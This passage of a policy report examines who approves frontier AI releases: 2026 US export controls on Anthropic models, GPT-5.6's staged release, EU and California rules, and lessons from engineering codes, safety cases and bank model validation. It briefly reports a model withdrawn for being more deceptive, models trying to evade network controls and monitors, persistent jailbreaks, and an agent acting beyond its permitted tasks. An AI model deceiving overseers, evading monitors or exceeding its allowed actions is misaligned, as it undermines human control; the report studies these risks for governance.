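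The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. That rule is about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally be an export to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department could argue that a foreign company could send millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the export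 rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority, and that its case was strongest for the model weights. But a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

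A company sued over the directive on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. In a letter quoted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for future models.

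Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new filters against harmful cybersecurity requests. The filters were strict enough that some routine coding tasks temporarily went to an older model, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The government also used a temporary license requirement to obtain Anthropic's promise of access to future models and safeguards before release.

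### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still unavailable, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, reportedly after the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office raised concerns (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 organizations that the government had approved.

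OpenAI's own rules did not require this. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported that its strongest version had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI was still uncertain enough to favor a phased release, but it objected to making government control over access a long-term default. It argued that the delay kept useful tools from people who defend computer systems.

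Nobody published criteria for choosing the first customers. OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list and received feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, which cites Wired. A hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its software would not have known what it had to prove or which official to ask.

The technical review was more orderly. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. Commerce then cleared a wide release, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* on July 8. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

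It is less clear who made the final decision. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were all involved, according to Quartz (2026). He described a collaborative process in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. This process may improve safeguards, but a release sign-off also needs a record of who accepted the remaining risk.

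| Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is "covered" | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Executive Order 14409; developers take part voluntarily | None; the test is classified |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control law, though its application to model access is doubtful | None |
| Delay and clearance of GPT-5.6 | Several senior officials, with Commerce giving clearance | No public legal order; OpenAI agreed to a request | None |

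### A rulebook for companies only

On August 4, the White House showed a group of AI companies the review framework it had been developing under the June order, but did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

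The US government has kept its AI rulebook private, but some of its contents are known. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rulebook covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Several officials would run the reviews, rather than a single agency. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems.

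The company's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which many rules don't cover. But it appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall after release, so the government would review only releases that a developer can still reverse.

The framework could be published without the test questions. A developer might train a model to do well on those questions if they were public. The NSA could keep them secret and still disclose who decides, what kinds of result lead to a delay and how a company can appeal. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

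### The case for mandatory vetting, and the objections

A mandatory review would cover even the developer least willing to volunteer, which may also have the weakest safeguards. It would also give the release decision to someone who does not lose revenue when a model is late. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts a proposal Amodei made two days before the government's letter arrived. He called for mandatory third-party tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism.

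A law could limit the government as well. Officials already have strong powers over developers through export controls, and the law could require evidence, a deadline and a right of appeal when they use those powers. Rozenshtein argues that Congress needs to set such limits if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

But Congress would have to decide what justifies refusing a release. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. Under one, the government restricts a model only if the model gives an attacker something that other available models do not. Under the other, a dangerous capability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it too.

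Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and three models already on sale can find the same flaws. The first test would allow its release, since withholding it would barely slow an attacker. The second test might block it. Anthropic used the first kind of argument to defend Fable. The first test makes more sense for hosted models that closely resemble their competitors, but it needs reviewers who know what every other model can do. It can also let risk build up if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Hoefer notes that the second test is easier to administer, which may tempt agencies to use it, and that waiting for proof of a new danger could mean acting too late.

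Critics of government approval also worry that politics will influence decisions. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but without a published standard, Anthropic could not show that it was treated differently from a competitor, and the government could not easily show that it was treated the same.

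A possible government stake in OpenAI raised a different concern. Altman confirmed on the day GPT-5.6 reached the public that the company was still discussing the stake. As an owner, the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI's releases, and perhaps in delays to its competitors' releases. An official who is independent of a developer's program managers may therefore still have a financial reason to approve a model.

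Some critics would object to licensing even if it were fair. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching and asks whether the government can switch off a model whenever someone finds one. Adam Thierer, one of its fellows, described the August framework as a de facto licensing regime made behind closed doors. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, even if the review was voluntary.

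The events of June and July support the complaints about secrecy more than they support the case against vetting itself. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and OpenAI released it widely within two weeks of the preview, so a government review need not take years. But one quick review of a cooperative company shows little about how a regulator would handle many models at once. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian-led body. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, wants the public to be able to see and question that oversight.

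### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The vice president presented the policy that day as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

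Under the Accord, six companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Internal controls are the checks a company builds into its own work. For example, the system that serves a model to customers might be set to load a new version only after two named people have approved it. An outside auditor could test whether this control works and whether anyone has bypassed it. This would be a compliance check, the kind of audit AI developers have had least often.

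Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could spend January learning how each company works, but until the standards exist, they will have to check it against its own rules or their own criteria.

The safety teams may make less difference, since most of these companies already have one. A new team would matter more if it could refuse a release or take a disagreement to the board. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps informal pressure, but no penalty under the Accord.

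### Who signs for a high-risk system in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts its name on a high-risk system, called the provider, must show that the system complies. For example, Article 17 requires a provider of software that ranks job applicants to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports. The quality management system must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each part.

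Before selling the software, the company assesses it through what the act calls internal control, which doesn't require an outsider's agreement. The company checks its quality system against Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that staff designed the software as the documentation describes. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the software and registers the software in an EU database.

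A named person must sign the declaration and state their function and on whose behalf they are signing. By issuing it, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. But the act does not require the signatory to have particular qualifications or to work outside program management, so a manager who has promised customers a release date could sign. The EU's rules for a drug company's Qualified Person are much stricter.

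Some systems must be checked by a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. Providers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces, can assess their own systems only if they fully apply recognized standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine their quality system and technical documentation. If standards are late, more providers could need a notified body. AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's existing procedure.

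A notified body can refuse a certificate, so its approval works as a license for that system. The provider usually chooses and pays the body, so it may look for a lenient one. The body's staff are still better protected from pressure than the FAA's delegated approvers at Boeing, because the provider does not decide their promotions.

Self-assessment is cheaper than outside inspection, and finding enough qualified outsiders to inspect every hiring program in Europe would be hard. National authorities can inspect a system later and order its withdrawal. But applicants whom the software unfairly rejected may never learn of the error, so authorities may receive few complaints.

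None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Responsibility for systemic risk under the EU Code

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of frontier models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

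Under that chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds that the model's risks meet those criteria. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve the report before then.

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for these risks into four roles:

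- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's methods are adequate.

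A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the commitment, but it can choose a different arrangement that suits its structure. The roles closely resemble the three lines of defense that Schuett applied to AI, with the board above them.

The separate monitoring role is the Code's closest equivalent to a technical authority. Kaplan could not have held it while he was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because he was also helping to lead model development. But the Code does not require the monitoring executive's consent to a release. The head of product can own the risk and, if the company's rules allow it, approve the launch over a chief risk officer's objection.

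In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on providers of these models. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignores a written warning from its chief risk officer takes a legal risk, because the Commission could later ask to see that warning.

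### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance for ensuring that people follow the framework. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

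The law does not require a particular person to approve the release or that person to be independent, so a framework could lawfully give the whole decision to the chief executive. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part.

A developer must follow the framework it publishes, so breaking a safety commitment in it can violate state law. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to two weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after one, but a commitment to "appropriate" testing would leave it much more room to decide how much to do. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then see that the rule changed, whereas they might not learn of a private waiver.

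SB 53 does more for employees who disagree with a release. It protects staff who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation if they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months. That schedule is useful for a persistent problem but could be far too slow for a launch that is a week away.

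Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so officials can learn about unreleased models.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. California has also shown that it will take a leading developer to court, as it did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. A lawsuit can harm a company far more than a fine, through legal bills, disclosure of internal documents and lost trust, so the threat of one may make executives more careful about what they approve. But courts usually examine a release decision months or years later.

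## What the approver signs against: design codes and their absence in AI

An engineer who approves a steel pressure tank works from a design code, a published standard that fixes the calculations, materials, margins and tests for a class of product. The manufacturer cannot change the code to suit one tank. Frontier AI has no design code. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework and can change it. An AI approver as independent as NASA's technical authorities would therefore still have much less to cite when refusing a release.

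### How a code settles an argument

In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. After this and other explosions, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote what is now its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Volunteer experts from industry, regulators and other groups keep it up to date.

Suppose an engineer is designing a cylindrical steel tank for compressed air. Livingston and Scavuzzo, in *Pressure Vessels*, give the code's formula for the thinnest wall the tank may have:

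t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

- t is the minimum wall thickness.
- P is the design pressure, here 2 megapascals (MPa), about 20 times the pressure of the atmosphere.
- R is the inside radius, here 500 mm.
- S is the allowable stress, the greatest pull per unit of area that the code lets this steel carry, here 138 MPa.
- E is the joint efficiency, a discount for the welded seam, which may be weaker than the plate. Here it is 0.85.

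The wall must be at least (2 × 500) / (138 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 2) = 1,000 / 116.1 = 8.6 mm thick. The formula holds only while P is below 0.385SE, according to Engineers Edge's *Thin Wall Pressure Vessels ASME Equation and Calculator*. For this tank, that limit is about 45 MPa, well above the 2 MPa used here. If the contents will corrode the steel, the designer adds a corrosion allowance to this thickness.

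Most of the safety margin is in S, which the designer looks up in the code's materials tables. A common steel plate for tanks like this one breaks at about 485 MPa, and the code divides that by 3.5 to get 138. The discount for the weld adds a little more, so the finished wall carries about a quarter of the stress that would break the plate. The choice of 3.5 was a judgment, but an ASME committee made it for everyone, and did so long before anybody designed this tank. (The committee had used 4 until 1999.)

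Suppose the manufacturer wants to use 8 mm plate it has in stock. A second engineer rearranges the formula and finds that an 8 mm wall can be rated for only 1.86 MPa. The first engineer may have 30 years' experience and may be right that the tank would never burst, but the second engineer can agree with all of this and still refuse to approve the design.

The manufacturer can also change how much of the welds is X-rayed. An E of 0.85 applies when inspectors X-ray the welds in spots. If they X-ray the full length, E rises to 1 and the required thickness falls to 7.3 mm, so the 8 mm plate will do. If they skip the X-rays, E falls to 0.7 and the wall must be 10.5 mm thick. The code therefore specifies how much extra steel makes up for less inspection, and a manager can choose the cheaper combination.

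Engineers still need judgment to use the code. *Stresses in Pressure Vessels*, a design handbook chapter, says that this part of the code does not require detailed analysis of every stress, because the safety factor and the rules for details cover high local stresses. But the designer must consider every load on the tank, such as wind or the weight of attached pipes, and choose how to analyze the loads that the formulas leave out. Two engineers could disagree about the wind load, but the 8.6 mm minimum would still apply.

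### What AI approvers have to work with

The developer in the report's first example required its safeguards to block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and its new model blocked 97. An approver can refuse the model because 97 is less than 99. But if a product manager asks why the requirement is 99, the approver has no design code to consult for the answer.

Engineers know when steel breaks because they have pulled many samples apart. Nobody has comparable data connecting the share of dangerous requests that an AI system's safeguards block to the chance of a biological attack. That chance also depends on how many people will try and how far one answer would help them. Even one person's chance of getting an answer is hard to calculate, because attempts are not independent, and a person who finds one way around the safeguards can use it again. If attempts were independent, someone who tried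 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer when the safeguards block 99 in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance when they block 97.

A capability threshold identifies the models that need stronger safeguards but does not provide a way to calculate how strong those safeguards should be. It is like the cutoff in ASME's rules for pressure vessels, which generally apply above 15 pounds per square inch (about 0.1 MPa), without the rest of the code.

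It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it was not relying on those assessments alone. Even so, two competent people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, with no calculation to settle the disagreement.

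Anthropic's first scaling policy included a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" intended to keep a gap between the models it had tested and models that would be dangerous. An engineer can check whether a tank meets the code's factor of 3.5, but Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had already criticized the policy for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification.

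An approver can at least compare a model's test score with an earlier model's. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An approver can apply a rule like "no worse than the last model" without knowing how much deception is acceptable. But the rule assumes the last model was safe enough, and a more capable model that deceives people at the same rate may do more damage.

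Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, cover how an organization runs its AI work. The organization must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have managers review the results, and outside bodies can certify that it does so. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to frontier risk. The certificate gives an approver some reason to believe that staff considered how many dangerous requests the safeguards should block and recorded their answer, but it is no evidence that the answer was right. A tank manufacturer with a similar certificate but no formula for wall thickness could document its decision carefully and still make the wall too thin.

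Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within that limit. AI developers mostly watch for a loosely defined condition and may then take an equally loosely defined action.

### Standards in progress

In the EU, high-risk systems are likely to get detailed standards before frontier models do. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonized standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which makes self-assessment easier.

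The standards missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October, and no standard in the series was finished by the end of the year. CEN and CENELEC were then aiming for late 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties on high-risk systems.

Even finished standards may not contain many numbers like S. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and one standard has to cover both systems that grade exams and systems that check travelers at borders. Such a standard could specify how to measure errors and leave the provider to decide how many are acceptable.

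Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's argument in September 2026 that standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be. Industry engineers also sit on ASME's committees, so company involvement does not in itself disqualify a standard. But those committees could study a long record of burst boilers, while the AI body will have few catastrophes to study, and its members are competitors who keep much of their data secret.

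Containment is probably the easiest part to codify. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several that an inspector could check, such as restricting an agent's network access to an approved list and confirming that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. A second engineer could refuse a restart because the shutdown mechanism had failed its test, regardless of what anyone believed about the model's intentions. But the agencies also recommend starting or resuming a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which is a matter of judgment.

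In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends that AI companies release rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with products. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argues against waiting for better standards because mature risk management could easily take decades. If companies do this, critics should worry less about rigor and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions.

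This is a good argument for having imperfect rules, and ASME revises its code too, but it is a weaker argument for letting the company that wants to release a model decide when to revise them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and science to make safe. It adds that the comparison is limited because, if the people who fear losing control of AI are right, that accident would be too dangerous to wait for and learn from.

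### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued for something much closer to an engineering specification. In 2021, Achiam wrote that rejecting safety practices from other fields was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later, Achiam imagined a document of hundreds of pages that would set out, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error was acceptable.

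Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew what the sensor had to measure, how often, with how little noise and in what conditions. Their models predicted its performance from its components, and they had large amounts of test data to compare with the models. They could not test the sensor inside the sun's atmosphere, but it worked there the first time.

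Byrnes then considers an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. In 1994, nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon's cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. An AI that could invent another new kind of business would be valuable because its work would be new, which is also why nobody could specify that work in advance.

Byrnes still wants the rigor, because he considers those engineering practices the bare minimum for any system that must work the first time in a new situation. But he does not know how to write or test the specification, which would probably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions. He and Achiam therefore mainly disagree about whether writing a long list of behaviors now would bring that rigor any closer.

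A specification could instead list what the AI must never do. A commenter on the post suggested Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers identify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers must keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes answered that a smart AI would find loopholes if it followed the letter of such a list, and that if it followed the spirit, the list could be a single line telling it not to do bad things.

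That is a strong answer about how to build a well-behaved AI, but an approver uses the list to settle what counts as a failure before anyone has seen the results. If the list forbids a model from sending files outside the company and the model sends one during testing, the approver can refuse the release, even if the developer insists that the file was harmless. The list does not protect against failures that its writers did not think of.

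Another commenter proposed starting with narrower tasks, such as making a single response from a language model withstand certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time, because car engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compared the proposal to engineering a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers per hour, and then driving it fast in cold rain. A success rate measured in one setting may drop sharply in another, and nobody had yet made a language model that could not be jailbroken.

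A third proposal was redundancy. A developer will have a data center full of AIs, so it could build a reliable system from unreliable AIs that check each other. This helps most if the AIs fail independently, but copies of one model are likely to share its flaws.

How complete a specification can be depends on the product. Software that ranks job applicants has one task, so its approver could work from a fairly complete specification. Developers also write long documents on how chatbots should handle requests about weapons or medical advice, and current models seem to follow them reasonably well. A general-purpose agent is harder to specify, because whoever approves its release is also approving uses that nobody has listed.

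### The safety case as a substitute

If nobody can write a design code, a developer can instead make a safety case for one system. Safety-critical industries were using safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

For example, a developer might claim that its programmers can use a new model without serious risk to outside computer systems. It might argue that the model is unlikely to get past the network controls, and that monitors would catch it in time if it tried. The evidence would include the model's failed attempts to break out and the monitors' success at catching planted misbehavior. A reviewer could object that planted misbehavior may be easier to spot than real misbehavior. The developer would then need better evidence or a weaker claim.

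Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, place the safety case last in an eight-step process for systems such as flight controls:

1. Describe the environment the system will work in.
2. Set requirements for what it must do there.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements that limit them.
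5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements.
8. Make the overall case that all of this is enough.

Learned models make steps 6 and 7 difficult because nobody understands well enough how any particular model works. General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, since their developers don't know where customers will use them. The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular airplane, whereas an AI developer releases something closer to the software alone.

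According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7, the verification. They trace the failures to step 5, where people check whether the safety requirements cover all the hazards, and give MCAS as an example. A design code therefore helps most with the work that aviation already does well. Both aircraft and AI approvers need judgment to find missing requirements, but the problem is more severe for AI approvers.

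When nobody can fully verify a part, the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a "guard", a simpler component that checks the part while it runs and that engineers can verify thoroughly. They complained that the AI safety frameworks they had read ignored such designs and relied on adjusting the model itself, which they likened to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Anthropic had in fact outlined four layers of safeguards in October 2024, including filters outside the main model, and OpenAI now combines several layers too. But Anthropic's planned filters were also learned models, so they would be hard to verify as well. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet is closer to the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind.

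### OpenAI's vetoes over training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply safety cases to reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs is stricter than its rules for launches. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case for a run looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Each of them can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. If someone finds a new security flaw that could invalidate it, staff must begin a plan to pause every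 affected run.

Some of the guidelines resemble a code. For instance, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically, so no one has to argue about whether the alert was serious.

The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. As written, they therefore give the head of safety a veto over a training run but not over the launch of the resulting model. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

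### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached an air duct that was very hot. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". People on the project tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

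QinetiQ was a separate company that advised the Ministry of Defence, not BAE, but its independence did little good because nobody there read the Nimrod safety case. An engineer can also approve a tank without doing the calculation, as Gillum did with the hotel walkways. But anyone else can do the tank calculation in a few minutes, whereas a second reader of the safety case would have had to work through a mass of documents and know a lot about the aircraft.

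Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, and he wanted them called "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. OpenAI's written dissent has a similar purpose. Outside readers can do much better than QinetiQ did, as METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows, but they need expertise, time and access to the evidence.

### How banks challenge their models

Banks have years of experience with independent reviewers who have no design code to apply. Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay. No official formula determines the right model, so specialists called validators examine each important model.

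US regulators issued guidance on managing model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". QinetiQ's advisers might have had all three and still failed, because having these qualities does not ensure that advisers carry out the analysis.

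A validator examines a model's assumptions and data, usually before the bank first uses the model. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation, it can limit the model's use and monitor it more closely in the meantime. The validator later compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 400 do, the validator can see that something is wrong without a design code.

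AI developers can do this for common failures by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in use, but not for catastrophes, which they hope never to observe.

Independent validators can also yield to pressure. In January 2012, with the 2011 guidance already in force, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new risk model for a trading unit that was exceeding its risk limits. Their checks were limited, and the unit wanted the model quickly. The new model cut the unit's reported risk roughly in half, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The unit later lost about $6 billion.

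The 2026 guidance is weaker in one respect, because regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, although they plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

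In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such AI, but it imposes no new requirements on banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. An approver might use the framework to limit an AI agent without predicting everything the agent will do. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that a bank may define an agent's permitted uses in testable terms and treat any action outside them as a failure, even if the result seems reasonable. For example, a customer service agent permitted to answer questions but not issue refunds would fail if it issued one, even to a customer who deserved it. This supports the commenters who wanted narrower tasks and forbidden outcomes, at least for an agent with a defined job.

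### What remains of a technical authority

| Function | With a design code | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Starts from the code and adds to it | Can set its own, but must defend every figure |
| Refusing a design | Can point to a calculation | Often has to rely on judgment |
| Granting a waiver | Can estimate how much margin it is giving up | Can record the departure, but may not know its effect |
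| Listing acceptable options | Can list designs that meet the code | Can do so for some parts, such as containment |
| Demanding evidence | Can require the tests in the code | Can still require tests, but must choose them |
| Checking the work | Can confirm that staff followed the procedure | Can do the same |
| Hearing dissent | Can escalate a dispute | Can do the same, and will probably have more disputes |

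Even without knowing exactly how safe a model is, an AI technical authority could set the requirement before testing begins, so that nobody can lower it after a disappointing result. It could also order an independent test, check that staff tested the version due for release, and insist on a written answer to every serious objection.

Without a design code, approvers could not say how close a decision is to danger. NASA's engineers can waive part of a valve's temperature margin and know roughly what they have given up, while an AI approver who accepts 97 blocked requests instead of 99 does not. Routine approvals would also be harder to delegate to less senior staff, who could check a wall thickness against a formula but would struggle to defend a contested judgment to an executive.

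Without a design code, a refusal to approve would be harder to sustain. An AI approver who doubts a model will often be in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had no written temperature limit to cite. The outcome may then depend on whether the rules require the release to wait until someone has answered the doubt.

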